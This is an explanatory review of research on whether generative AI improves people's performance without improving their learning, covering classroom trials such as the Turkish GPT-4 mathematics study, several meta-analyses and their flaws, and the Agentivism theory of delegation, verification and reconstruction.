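# Why people can do better with generative AI without learning more: delegation, verification and reconstruction

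## How can someone do better with AI without learning more?

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, code or images on request. People use it to write essays, solve equations and fix computer programs, and they often produce better work, or finish sooner, than they would alone. Yet they can end up no better at doing the same kind of task without it.

Psychologists distinguish performance from learning. Performance is how well a person does a task at a given moment, with whatever help is available. Learning is gaining knowledge or skill that remains after time has passed and the help is gone, and that the person can use on new problems. In April 2026, education researchers Lixiang Yan and Dragan Gašević proposed Agentivism, the idea that how much people learn depends on what they hand to the AI, how they check its output and whether they later rebuild the result themselves.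 Testing this idea requires telling learning apart from performance, and performance is much easier to measure.

### What practice scores can hide

The distinction between learning and performance is far older than chatbots. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, trace it to experiments such as one from 1930, in which rats ran a maze every day for 17 days. Some found food at the end each time and made fewer and fewer mistakes. Others found none for the first ten days and seemed to learn nothing. When food appeared on day 11, their errors immediately dropped to about the level of the rats fed from the start, because they had already learned the route but had no reason to use it.

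The reverse case, in which people perform well but learn little, matters more for AI. In a 1968 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people practised following a moving target with a joystick, and another person physically guided the movements of one group. The guided group did better during training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group did no better than people who had only watched. Similarly, students learning to calculate the volumes of four solid shapes solved more practice problems when they finished all the problems on one shape before starting the next, but a week later the students who had practised the shapes in a mixed order did better.

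Bjork and Bjork (2020), in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, explain why better performance can come with less learning by distinguishing two strengths of a memory. Storage strength is how well a person has learned something, or how densely it connects with the other things they know. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind right now, and current performance reflects only retrieval strength. In their theory, the more easily something already comes to mind, the less further study adds to its storage strength. A little forgetting between sessions therefore lets the next session add more, while practice that keeps everything fresh improves current performance but adds little storage strength. Seeing a finished AI answer on the screen may have a similar effect, but this is an extrapolation, because the theory grew out of research on animals, word lists and simple movements.

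Desirable difficulties are conditions that slow people down during practice but help them later. Examples include spacing out study sessions, mixing different types of problem, and trying to recall an answer before looking it up. Bjork and Bjork have repeatedly stressed the word "desirable". A difficulty helps only if the learner knows enough to overcome it, so harder practice is not always better. A beginner who cannot get started on a problem gains nothing from being left alone with it.

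### Handing over the work, and how much help to give

People have long offloaded mental work. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines this as using physical action to change what a task requires a person to process, so that it demands less thought. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. Most offloading is sensible, but it becomes a problem for learning when it removes the work that was meant to teach, as when a student asks for the solution to a homework problem assigned only for practice.

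Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguished effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with it, from effects *of* a technology, which appear when the person works without it. They argued that both depend on how mindfully the person takes part. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* compares the effect *with* a technology to playing the piano more rhythmically while a metronome ticks. An effect *of* the metronome would be a better sense of rhythm after it was switched off.

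Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, apply the same idea to tools like ChatGPT. They accept that offloading can free working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, but they worry about what the person does with the freed capacity. Learners who use AI to check drafts and read task criteria, as well as to write, may stop monitoring their own work and so not find out where it is weak. The article is a short commentary on other people's experiments, and its claims about mechanism are better read as a research agenda than as findings. It calls for studies of how generative AI affects the way people take in, store and recall knowledge.

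How much help to give is also an old problem in designing teaching programs. The designers of Cognitive Tutors, a family of programs that choose problems based on each student's record, have to decide when the program should offer information and when it should withhold it. Too much help lets students copy, and too little leaves them stuck in undesirable difficulty. Researchers call this the assistance dilemma, and in 2007 they considered it a fundamental open problem. A general-purpose chatbot usually gives the answer when asked, so learners decide how much help to get, and they choose badly. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of students rated cramming above spaced study, despite evidence from hundreds of experiments that spacing works better.

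### Four measurements

The *assisted score* measures how well people do with AI available, so it reflects both the person and the tool. That is the right measure if the work itself is what matters and the tool will always be there, but it is a poor guide to what the person could do alone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), an experiment with assisted and unassisted rounds, participants who scored higher with AI tended to score lower without it. The rank correlation among 97 people was −0.31, where −1 would be a completely reversed order. Relying on the AI may have kept some people from learning, or weaker participants may have relied on it more; the correlation cannot distinguish these explanations. People's own ratings are not a dependable guide either, because after the unassisted round, those who had used AI rated their success higher than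 the comparison group did, but their scores were not reliably higher.

An *immediate unaided test* takes the AI away in the same session, or very soon after. It measures only what people can do alone at that moment, and this can mislead, since the guided group in the joystick experiment was still ahead on the early tests. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a framework for studying AI fact-checking tools, distinguishes what a tool contributes now from how earlier use of it affected people. Comparing people working with the tool and people working without it, straight after practice, gives what Trattner calls the tool-removal cost. This measures the tool's current contribution, like the time a calculator saves on long division. To measure the effect of earlier use, researchers have to compare people who practised with the tool and people who practised some other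 way, and test both groups without it.

A *delayed unaided test* comes hours, days or weeks later, and is the closest thing to a direct measure of learning. Bjork and Bjork even write that learning "can only be measured at a delay". But people drop out during the delay, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. People who take the test at home may use AI without saying so. Recalling something also strengthens the memory of it, so a quiz on Monday changes the result of a quiz on Friday. Some of the memory experiments avoided this by testing different people at each delay.

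Tests of *transfer to new problems* measure whether people can use what they learned on problems they have not seen. A delayed test that reuses old problems may only measure memory for particular answers, which is why Trattner's protocol uses new claims for people to judge. It is hard to decide how new the problems should be. Someone who has learned to solve one type of equation may solve a slightly altered version but fail a word problem that needs the same method. Failing the word problem does not mean that they learned nothing.

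In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) had 55 computing students write three short programs with the help of either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs and the search group 69%. Immediately afterwards, the students answered ten questions about the work without access to the code, and the ChatGPT group scored lower, at 41% against 53%. Two days later, the scores on the same questions were 39% and 52%. Some questions covered general programming ideas and others covered details of the student's own solution, so the quiz was closer to a test of recall than of transfer, and nobody had to write a new program alone. The ChatGPT group also spent about 16 minutes on the programs, compared with 24 for the search group, and less time with the material could account for some of the gap in quiz scores.

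### A worked example, with invented numbers

Suppose a school wants to know whether an AI helper improves students' algebra. It runs a randomised trial, assigning 200 students by lottery, half to practise with the helper and half to practise without it. If the students chose for themselves, the keenest or the most desperate might pick the AI, and the school couldn't separate the tool's effect from differences between the students. With a lottery, the groups differ only by chance, apart from how they practise. Trattner recommends comparing students by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the tool as intended, because dropping the non-users brings self-selection back in.

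All the figures below are invented. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| When | AI group | Control group | Difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice, no AI | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| During practice, AI group has AI | 84 | 64 | +20 | +1.0 |
| Next day, no AI | 62 | 60 | +2 | +0.1 |
| A week later, no AI | 46 | 54 | −8 | −0.4 |

An effect size lets people compare results from tests with different scales. It is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If the SD is 20 points on every test here, the practice result is (84 − 64) / 20 = 1.0. When scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.0 means that the average AI student beats about 84% of the control group, and an effect of −0.4 means that the average AI student beats only about a third of it.

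A school that judged the helper by practice scores would buy it. A school that tested students the next day would find almost no difference, and one that tested them a week later would conclude that the helper did harm. Carry-over is the share of a gain that remains on an unaided test. In this example, 2 of the 20 points remain the next day, a carry-over of 10%, and none remain after a week.

With 100 students in each group, the margin of error on a difference between groups is about 5.5 points either way. The next-day result could therefore reflect anything from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 7.5, so finding no difference would not show that there is none. The week-later loss is clearer, at between 2.5 and 13.5 points.

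The comparison group matters as much as the timing. If a third group had spent the practice time on something unrelated and scored 32 a week later, the AI group would be 14 points ahead of it, an effect of +0.7. Practice with the helper would then have led to higher scores than no practice, but lower scores than practice without the helper. Which comparison matters depends on what the students would otherwise have been doing.

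Effect sizes also depend on the spread of scores. In the ChatGPT experiment, the assisted scores bunched near the top, with an SD of 12 points, compared with 19 in the search group. Dividing the 20-point gap by the smaller SD gives about 1.7, and by the larger about 1.05. Bergh and colleagues used Hedges' g, which combines the two SDs and corrects for small samples. They got 1.24 in favour of ChatGPT on the programs, and 0.71 and 0.77 against it on the two quizzes.

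An average effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the studies measured. Yan and colleagues object to a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, which found an average effect of 0.7 across 69 studies of tools like ChatGPT. It set out to examine "student learning" but reported on "academic performance", and they think the figure probably reflects success on the immediate task, though they do not re-sort the 69 studies to show this. *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, a review for Microsoft by Kathleen Walker and Mihaela Vorvoreanu, offers some support. It found that definitions of a learning outcome vary widely between studies, and that many early studies measured motivation and engagement rather than skill.

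### Never learned, lost, or out of reach today

A low unaided score after using AI can have different causes, and the remedies differ. The person may never have learned the skill, may have learned it and lost it, or may still have it but have performed below their ability that day.

In the invented trial, the AI group learned less than the control group but did not lose any skill they started with. Their score rose from 30 at the start to 46 a week after practice, while the control group reached 54. Trattner notes that, in general, a lower score than the comparison group on a delayed test does not show that anyone got worse. *AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026), a proposal for judging what remains after AI-assisted work, sets out the evidence that different claims need. One demonstration shows what a person can do at that time, a claim that they have kept a skill needs a later test, and a claim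 that they have grown needs an earlier test to compare with. A claim that AI caused a loss of skill also needs an earlier test, along with a similar group who went without AI, because people get rusty for other reasons.

In the ChatGPT experiment, the students who used ChatGPT seem mostly to have failed to learn the material in the first place. The gap was already there at the end of the session and had not grown by a statistically detectable amount two days later, but with 55 students that is weak evidence that the groups forgot equally. One result suggests that the ChatGPT group forgot more. The share of that group who could not reproduce any line of their own code rose from 24% right after the session to 41% two days later, while in the search group it stayed at 4%. Bergh and colleagues ran no statistical test on that question.

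A skill that seems to have vanished may not be lost for good. In Bjork and Bjork's theory, storage strength never goes away, so the skill has only become hard to retrieve. Relearning is a practical test, because if the skill comes back in a fraction of the time it first took to learn, much of it was still there.

Underperformance on the day is the easiest of these to mistake for missing skill. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1969 experiment in which people learned to climb a ladder. Those with little rest between attempts climbed fewer rungs in training but caught up with the well-rested group on a later test. Tiredness had hidden what they had learned, much as the lack of food had hidden it in the rats. Someone who has just had an AI taken away might be annoyed or bored, or might see no point in trying, and a low score on a single test at that moment would look like missing skill. One way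 to check is to test them again on another day, when they have a reason to do well.

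## How often do gains made with AI vanish when the AI is taken away?

In the autumn of 2023, researchers ran a real trial much like the imaginary algebra one above, at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly a thousand pupils practised mathematics, some with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and afterwards they all sat an exam without AI. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports that pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% worse in the exam.

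### A mathematics trial in Turkey

The pupils had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher went over a topic the class had already studied, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. Practice and exam both counted towards the final grade, so pupils had a reason to try hard at each. This makes it less likely that the exam scores reflect boredom or annoyance at losing the AI.

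Only the practice differed between classes. The school had already placed pupils in classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three groups. The control classes had their notes and textbook. The GPT Base classes also had a chat window much like ChatGPT's, with hidden instructions for GPT-4 to tutor pupils and follow their requests. The GPT Tutor classes had the same window with much longer instructions, which included teachers' notes on each problem's correct solution, the usual mistakes and how to respond to them. These instructions also told GPT-4 to offer hints but never the whole solution.

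The 2024 preprint of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports scores on a scale from 0 to 1. In practice, control pupils averaged 0.284, while GPT Base raised scores by 0.137 (48%) and GPT Tutor by 0.361 (127%). In the exam, control pupils averaged 0.321. The GPT Base pupils scored 0.054 (17%) lower. The GPT Tutor pupils scored 0.004 lower, with a margin of error of about 0.025 either way, so the trial detected no difference between them and the control pupils.

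The percentages look dramatic partly because the problems were hard and the control pupils scored low. On the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored about 5 points out of 100 (0.19 SD) lower than those who had no AI. Pupils who had practised with GPT Tutor scored level with those who had no AI, even though GPT Tutor had more than doubled practice scores. AI also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger pupils during practice, but that effect had gone by the exam.

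The unaided exam came straight after practice, so the trial cannot show whether the loss grew or shrank in the following weeks. The GPT Base pupils gained less from the practice period than pupils who used a textbook, but the trial does not show that they lost skills they already had.

### Wrong answers or copied answers

The pupils may have learned wrong methods from GPT-4, or they may have let it do the practice for them. It was wrong often enough to mislead them. The researchers sent GPT Base the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly only 51% of the time, with reasoning errors in 42% of cases and arithmetic errors in 8%.

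Bastani and colleagues used these error rates to test the two explanations. If faulty reasoning had misled the pupils, they should have done especially badly on the exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 usually got wrong. Its reasoning errors lowered their practice marks, but the researchers detected no extra loss on the matching exam problems. They also expected pupils who read the answers carefully to lose fewer practice marks to arithmetic slips than to faulty reasoning, because high school pupils can spot a slip more easily than a wrong method. Slips lowered practice marks about as much as faulty reasoning did, which suggests that the pupils were copying.

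The chat records are consistent with this. GPT Base pupils most often just asked for the answer, and in all but a small fraction of their conversations they either did that or simply pasted in the question. GPT Tutor pupils sent more messages and spent 13% more time with the tool. Over the four sessions, they increasingly tried the problems themselves and asked for help when stuck.

Newer models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so pupils now run little risk of learning a wrong method from them. Pupils can still copy answers, which earns more marks when the answers are right. For problems that GPT-4 always got right, the researchers' statistical model gives rough estimates of a practice gain of 0.362, about as large as GPT Tutor's, and an exam loss of 0.035. A perfectly accurate GPT Base would therefore have greatly raised practice scores, with no sign of any benefit in the exam. The estimated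 exam loss has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way, so it is also consistent with no harm. Copying is the better explanation for the exam loss, but the trial does not prove that it caused all of it.

The trial also cannot show which feature of GPT Tutor protected the pupils. The tutor had the teachers' solutions and withheld answers, and no group used a version with only one of these features.

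In surveys at the end of each session, the GPT Base pupils did not think they had done worse in the exam or learned less than the control pupils. The GPT Tutor pupils thought they had done significantly better, though they had not. This matters outside the trial because a pupil who does not notice the loss has no reason to use the chatbot differently next time.

### A surprise test and a set of essays

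In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), André Barcaui of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro left a much longer gap before testing. He randomly assigned 120 business undergraduates to study topics in artificial intelligence either with ChatGPT, with little guidance on how to use it, or with traditional materials only. After 45 days he gave them an unannounced test. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the questions right and the traditional group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD.

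Only 85 of the 120 students took that test. If the 35 who missed it differed between the groups, for example because more struggling students dropped out of one group, the result could be too large or too small. The ChatGPT group had also spent less time preparing, 3.2 hours against 5.8, so the trial cannot show whether an hour of study with ChatGPT teaches less than an hour without it. The difference in time matters less if the question is what happens when students have ChatGPT, since finishing sooner is one of the main things they use it for. Barcaui also expected the ChatGPT group to forget faster, but a single test at 45 days cannot show whether they forgot faster or had learned less to begin with.

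People can also produce better work with AI without learning measurably more. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 117 university students to revise an essay with help from ChatGPT, a human expert, writing analytics tools, or nothing extra. The ChatGPT group improved their essays the most, but the four groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned about the topic or how well they could apply that knowledge elsewhere.

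Fan and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may encourage "metacognitive laziness". They worry that students hand over not only the writing but also metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking, such as planning a piece of work or checking one's understanding. The groups approached the task differently, but the experiment found no difference in learning, so it did not show that the different approaches reduced it. With about 29 students in each group, it could easily have missed an effect of up to half an SD in either direction. Yan and colleagues cite the experiment when they argue that handing over such work can also stunt intrinsic motivation, the enjoyment of a task for its own sake. But the four groups reported equal intrinsic motivation afterwards.

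The table below gives these results as effect sizes and adds the programming experiment by Bergh and colleagues. The effect sizes for Bastani and colleagues use the control group's SD.

| Experiment | With AI | Without AI | When the unaided test came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | +0.48 | −0.19 | Same session |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | +1.26 | −0.01 | Same session |
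| Bergh and colleagues | +1.24 | −0.77 | Two days later |
| Barcaui | 2.6 hours quicker | −0.68 | 45 days later |
| Fan and colleagues | Better essays | No detectable difference | After the essay |

The losses are larger in the two experiments with a delay before the test, as the theory of desirable difficulties would predict. But these experiments also differ in subject, age group and type of test, and Bergh and colleagues found nearly the same gap two days later as on the day itself.

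### Pooling the studies

The most useful pooled evidence comes from programming. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) pooled ten studies, with 1,069 participants, that compared the exam scores of people who had learned to program with AI and without it. The average effect was 0.14 SD in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47. This range of averages, all of which fit the data reasonably well, includes zero, so the studies do not show a reliable gain or loss.

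The average combines two kinds of exam. In three of the studies the AI group could still use AI during the exam, and the effect was 0.76. In the other seven nobody could, and the effect was −0.06, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24. Whether the exam allowed AI accounted for about 45% of the variation between studies. Maier and colleagues examined five other features, including study length, programming language and whether researchers assigned people at random, and none accounted for any of the variation.

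Three studies are not many, and six of the ten did not assign people at random. Even so, the result is what we would expect if the gain depended on having the tool. On average, programming students seem to lose the gains they made with AI when it is taken away, but they don't seem to end up worse off than students who didn't use it. Individual courses may differ greatly from this average. Maier and colleagues estimated so much variation between studies that the true effect in a given setting could plausibly be a full SD below or above zero.

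Broader meta-analyses report much larger benefits. *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 69 studies and found an average effect of 0.7, which Yan and colleagues suspect reflects performance rather than learning. The programming results fit that suspicion, since Maier and colleagues found a similar effect, 0.76, when students could still use AI in the exam. But they don't prove it, because the two meta-analyses cover different subjects and mostly different kinds of test. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights*, a commentary on recent meta-analyses, argues more generally that their choice of outcome measures severely limits the conclusions they support.

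Another large average comes from a paper that has since been retracted. In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan, of Hangzhou Normal University in China, published a meta-analysis of 51 studies in a Nature Portfolio journal. According to the abstract, which the website Human Progress reproduced, ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 SD. 404 Media reported the retraction in *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*. It came almost a year after publication, after two Norwegian scholars had complained.

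The problems go well beyond one paper. In *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, an article for the education news site The Hechinger Report, Barshay (2026) counts 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, all reporting substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a professor at Ivy Tech, a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of them and a sample of the studies they pooled. He found impossible statistics and references to papers that do not exist. Many of the underlying studies did not measure what AI added to learning. One compared nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI against students who had no study sessions, and another measured whether students felt less anxious after chatting with a bot. The 14 papers have been cited more than 3,000 times.

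Justin Reich, who studies teaching at MIT, said in an online seminar on the audit that all these meta-analyses are flawed. That goes further than the audit, which covered 14 of the 39. The National Education Policy Center (NEPC) at the University of Colorado quotes O'Neill's conclusion that none of those 14 "had a coherent construct", meaning that none clearly defined what it was measuring.

Publication bias, the tendency of studies with positive results to be published more often than those with null or negative ones, may also have inflated the averages. O'Neill found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which pooled 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses, found strong evidence of severe publication bias. It concluded that AI plausibly helps people learn, but that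 the existing evidence is too poor to support recommendations for schools. Maier and colleagues found no sign of publication bias among their learning studies, but the usual tests can easily miss it with only ten studies.

A newer meta-analysis by Gülsen Gençdal and Nazım Çoğaltay found that AI had an average effect of 0.80 on learning. In *Why This AI Meta-Analysis Tells Us Less Than It Seems*, Pedro De Bruyckere (2026) regards the method as solid, but notes that the pooled studies cover everything from rule-following tutoring programs to chatbots. He compares this to studying "transport" by averaging bicycles, cars, trains and aeroplanes. Even with a solid method, an average across such different tools is little help in predicting whether a particular pupil will still be able to solve an equation after using one of them.

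### Fewer studies, better chosen

Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University started with more than 800 papers relevant to primary and secondary (K-12) education for their review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*. They used a language model to look for studies that could show cause and effect, checked its choices themselves, and kept 20. In these studies, AI reliably improved pupils' mathematics practice, programming and writing while they had it, but results were mixed when they worked without it. None of the 20 examined pupils' own use of AI in American schools.

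In an update Stanford published on 10 November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues brought the total to 52 papers, 42 of them on students' own use of AI. They distinguish using AI to produce work, such as drafting an essay, from using it to support learning, such as having it explain new material. They found learning support more promising, but neither use consistently improved learning.

Several of the experiments in their tables resemble the Turkish trial, with a gain during assisted work that did not last:

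- In a semester-long discrete mathematics course with 155 students, early access to AI feedback on proofs improved homework but not exam scores.
- Twenty-two programmers did better with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but not when they repeated the tasks alone about a week later. Their scores fell more than those of people who had first worked with a human partner.
- When teaching assistants used AI suggestions to comment on economics essays, students wrote better revisions but did not score significantly higher on a later test.
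- Among 97 graduate students in data science, AI improved the debugging hints that they wrote, but a later test showed no significant difference in what they had learned.

Most of these experiments are small, and failing to detect a gain among 22 programmers is weak evidence that there was none. Gains sometimes last. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students who learned an unfamiliar topic with AI still knew more a week later.

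The updated review also weakens a lesson people often draw from the Turkish trial, that a good AI tutor withholds answers. Cao and colleagues (2026) had 199 American college students practise with GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. Some received the correct answer and an explanation right after each attempt, while others received encouragement and hints first. The first group scored higher on the test afterwards. Walker and colleagues suggest that the two trials' results may differ because of the quality of the hints, which teachers helped write in Turkey but the AI generated in the later experiment. Another possible reason is that the American students had already tried each problem when they saw the answer, whereas the GPT Base pupils could ask for it before doing any work.

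Most of the 52 papers concern university students, and Walker and colleagues drew them from a repository that consists mainly of preprints, which other researchers have not yet formally reviewed. In the American studies that found lasting gains, the follow-up tests came three days to a week after the learning. The evidence does not yet show whether gains can last much longer.

### Riley's pessimism and Deming's optimism

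Informed commentators disagree about what this literature shows. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, argues that pupils are learning less because they are automating their own thinking. Earlier educational software often failed because few pupils used it as its designers intended. He thinks generative AI has the opposite problem, because pupils use it without encouragement and schools do not control how. A trial of four teacher-supervised sessions may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when a pupil does homework alone with a phone.

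Riley relies mainly on *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, a June 2026 working paper by David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu. They followed about 27,000 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12. About 80% of the pupils started using generative AI between 2023 and 2025, and after five months about half of those had stopped doing their homework on their own. Scores on closed-book tests fell over time. Riley reports that by June 2025, performance on the high school entrance exam had dropped by 24%.

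The study included far more pupils and ran for far longer than any of the classroom experiments, and its tests mattered to the pupils. But the pupils chose whether and when to start using AI, so the size of the estimated loss depends on how well the researchers separated the effect of AI from the pupils' reasons for starting to use it.

Other field data give mixed support. Walker and colleagues analyzed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a mathematics practice platform. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on problems that they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to enter. On supervised tests, their odds of answering the pasteable problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. But Nick Huntington-Klein (September 2026) estimated that educational ChatGPT use had an effect close to zero on American high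 school test scores, with any effect smaller than roughly 0.04 SD, according to the summary in Stanford's research repository. A loss as large as the Chinese one should have been detectable at that precision, unless American pupils delegated much less of their homework to AI.

In January 2026 the economist David Deming was closer to Riley's position. He argued that AI removes the friction from learning and makes it tempting to take the easy way out, and the few good studies he could find showed that AI without guardrails did harm. By November he had read 75 studies, most of them randomised trials. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026), he classifies 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative, and says they made him more hopeful that AI can improve learning.

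Deming also checked whether publication bias could explain the pattern. He looked for studies whose researchers had publicly registered their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to bury an unwelcome result. Of the 14 he could confirm, 9 were positive, or 64%, almost the same as the 65% among all 75. This is reassuring, but with only 14 studies the margin of error runs from about 35% to 87%. Registration also exposes a buried result only if someone searches the registry for studies that never appeared, and Deming counted only studies he could read. O'Neill's finding about the calls for papers does not directly contradict Deming's, because O'Neill examined a much wider and weaker set of studies.

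Counting positive studies is also a crude way to judge whether gains last without the AI. It gives an experiment with 20 people the same weight as one with thousands. Deming's review covers AI for learning, feedback and writing, and his totals combine studies that took the AI away before the test with studies that let people keep it. Maier and colleagues found that this difference mattered more than any other they examined.

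Deming and Riley agree on the facts more than their conclusions suggest. Deming calls the status quo the worst way to use AI, because most schools either accept AI without clear guidelines or ban it without being able to enforce the ban. He gives the example of a Brown University course that banned AI, where students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm and 49% on a supervised final. The exams differed, and many students dropped the course between them, so the gap does not measure what AI did to their learning, but it does show how much a score can differ from what students can do alone. Deming is optimistic about students who do their own thinking first and then use AI as a tutor or critic, and he believes teachers can help more students do this. Riley sees little sign so far that adults are willing to step in.

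## What do delegation, verification and reconstruction mean in this debate?

How people use AI may matter more than whether they use it. In the Turkish trial, compared with pupils without AI, those who mostly asked a chatbot for answers did worse in the exam, while those who got hints did about as well. Yan and Gašević (2026) offer a theory of why in *Agentivism*. They define learning with AI as durable growth in what a person can do, which happens when they delegate selectively, check the AI's contributions and rework the result into knowledge that outlasts the session.

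They call this a "mid-range" theory, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for something narrower than a general theory and broader than a summary of findings. It has no equations and does not predict how large any effect will be. It is meant to identify what researchers should vary and measure.

### One essay, four steps

Yan and Gašević list four mechanisms: delegated agency, epistemic monitoring and verification, reconstructive internalization, and transfer under reduced support. To see how they fit together, suppose a 15-year-old has to write an essay on whether her town should ban cars from its centre, and can use a chatbot.

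*Delegated agency* is the division of work between her and the chatbot. The idea builds on the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of proxy agency, in which people get results by relying on others to act for them. The most important factor is which parts of the work she hands over. She might choose her own position, decide what evidence would support it, and then ask the chatbot for objections and a rough version of two paragraphs. Or she might paste in the question and pick the best of three drafts, in which case the chatbot has framed the problem and set the standard of evidence, and she has only chosen among the results. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where researchers debated whether efficiency gains from AI necessarily reduce human reflection. Gašević, a co-author, takes the view in Agentivism that they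 need not.

*Epistemic monitoring and verification* means judging whether the AI's contributions are true, relevant and good enough for the task. Suppose the draft claims shop takings rose by 20% when another city banned cars. The pupil looks for the source, finds that the city has a metro and her town does not, and decides the figure is weak evidence for her town. Yan and Gašević treat this checking as part of her learning as well as a precaution, because it makes her think about what would support the claim.

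*Reconstructive internalization*, or reconstruction, is the step that should teach her to make the essay's argument herself. She closes the chat and writes the argument again, because changing a few words in the chatbot's draft would not be enough. She has reconstructed it if she can explain why it works, recognise where it would fail, adapt it to a new case, or reproduce the reasoning with less help.

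*Transfer under reduced support* comes two weeks later, when she writes an essay in class, without AI, on whether the school should ban phones. If she now argues better than she could have before, she has learned something. Yan and Gašević call transfer a mechanism, but they also describe it as the criterion for whether learning has happened, so in practice the theory has three proposed causes and one test.

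The three causes depend on one another. Delegation determines what work is left for the pupil, verification keeps her judging that work, and reconstruction makes the result her own. Yan and Gašević do not claim that everyone must follow the same sequence, and they don't say how far one step can make up for another. A pupil who pastes the question into a chatbot but spends the evening rebuilding its essay from memory has delegated badly and reconstructed well. It is unclear whether she would learn more or less than a classmate who wrote his own first draft, had the chatbot polish it and never looked at it again.

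### Six predictions

Yan and Gašević derive six propositions from these mechanisms. They do not list the results that would refute the propositions, but the wording of each suggests one.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. People learn more when they frame the problem, set the criteria and justify the answer than when AI simply delivers it. | People who get direct answers do as well or better on later unaided tests. |
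| 2. Tools that make people check, compare sources or justify accepting AI output improve later transfer, even if they are less convenient. | Compulsory checking slows people down and leaves them no better at new problems. |
| 3. People who substantially re-explain or rework AI material understand more later than people who accept it or edit it lightly. | People assigned to rework an AI answer remember no more than people assigned to read it. |
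| 4. When people do little checking or rebuilding, their scores with AI are only weakly related to their later scores without it. | Among such passive users, those who do best with AI also reliably do best alone. |
| 5. The way people work with AI predicts their later learning better than the quality of the finished product. | Grades on the finished product predict later learning just as well as records of the process. |
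| 6. Over time, repeated easy delegation without rebuilding goes with poorer calibration and more dependence on AI. | Long-term users who never rebuild anything still judge their ability accurately and cope when AI is unavailable. |

There is some evidence against the first prediction, since immediate answers led to higher test scores than hints in the trial by Cao and colleagues. A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that those students had tried each problem first, so they had not handed over the thinking. But then the prediction needs to define more strictly what "direct answer delivery" covers.

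The fourth prediction could come true just because the AI does nearly all the work. Everyone's assisted score would then be close to the top, and a score that barely varies cannot correlate strongly with anything. In that case, we would learn little about checking or rebuilding from a weak correlation.

For the fifth, *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026), a theoretical framework for studying how people think with AI over time, includes a sharper test of a similar claim. Researchers would test whether, among people whose assisted work was equally good, the way they worked helps predict what they can later do alone. If it doesn't, the claim is weaker.

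Tests of the third and sixth predictions can easily mislead, because keen pupils probably both rewrite more and remember more. Yan and Gašević accept that the sixth is "more plausible than fully established", since most studies so far cover short tasks and the prediction is about long periods.

### The case against four older theories

A new theory needs a reason to exist, and Yan and Gašević argue that four established ones each leave something out.

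Behaviourism explains learning through reward and repetition. It can explain why asking a chatbot becomes a habit, since the answers are quick and save effort. But the theory gives us no way to tell whether a pupil has gained a skill or can do the task only with the chatbot.

Cognitivism concerns memory, attention and mental representation. It explains why someone who offloads work may remember less of it. Yan and Gašević think cognitivism does not specify when offloading helps learning, when it replaces learning, or how people turn an AI-assisted result back into a skill of their own.

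According to constructivism, people build understanding through experience and conversation. But a chatbot can seem like a knowledgeable partner without being reliable, so a pupil can have a long, engaged discussion with it and come away with badly supported ideas.

In 2005, the education theorist George Siemens proposed connectivism, which treats learning as making connections across a network of people and information sources. Those sources mostly stored or passed on information. Generative AI also writes new explanations, persuades, and influences what the learner does next.

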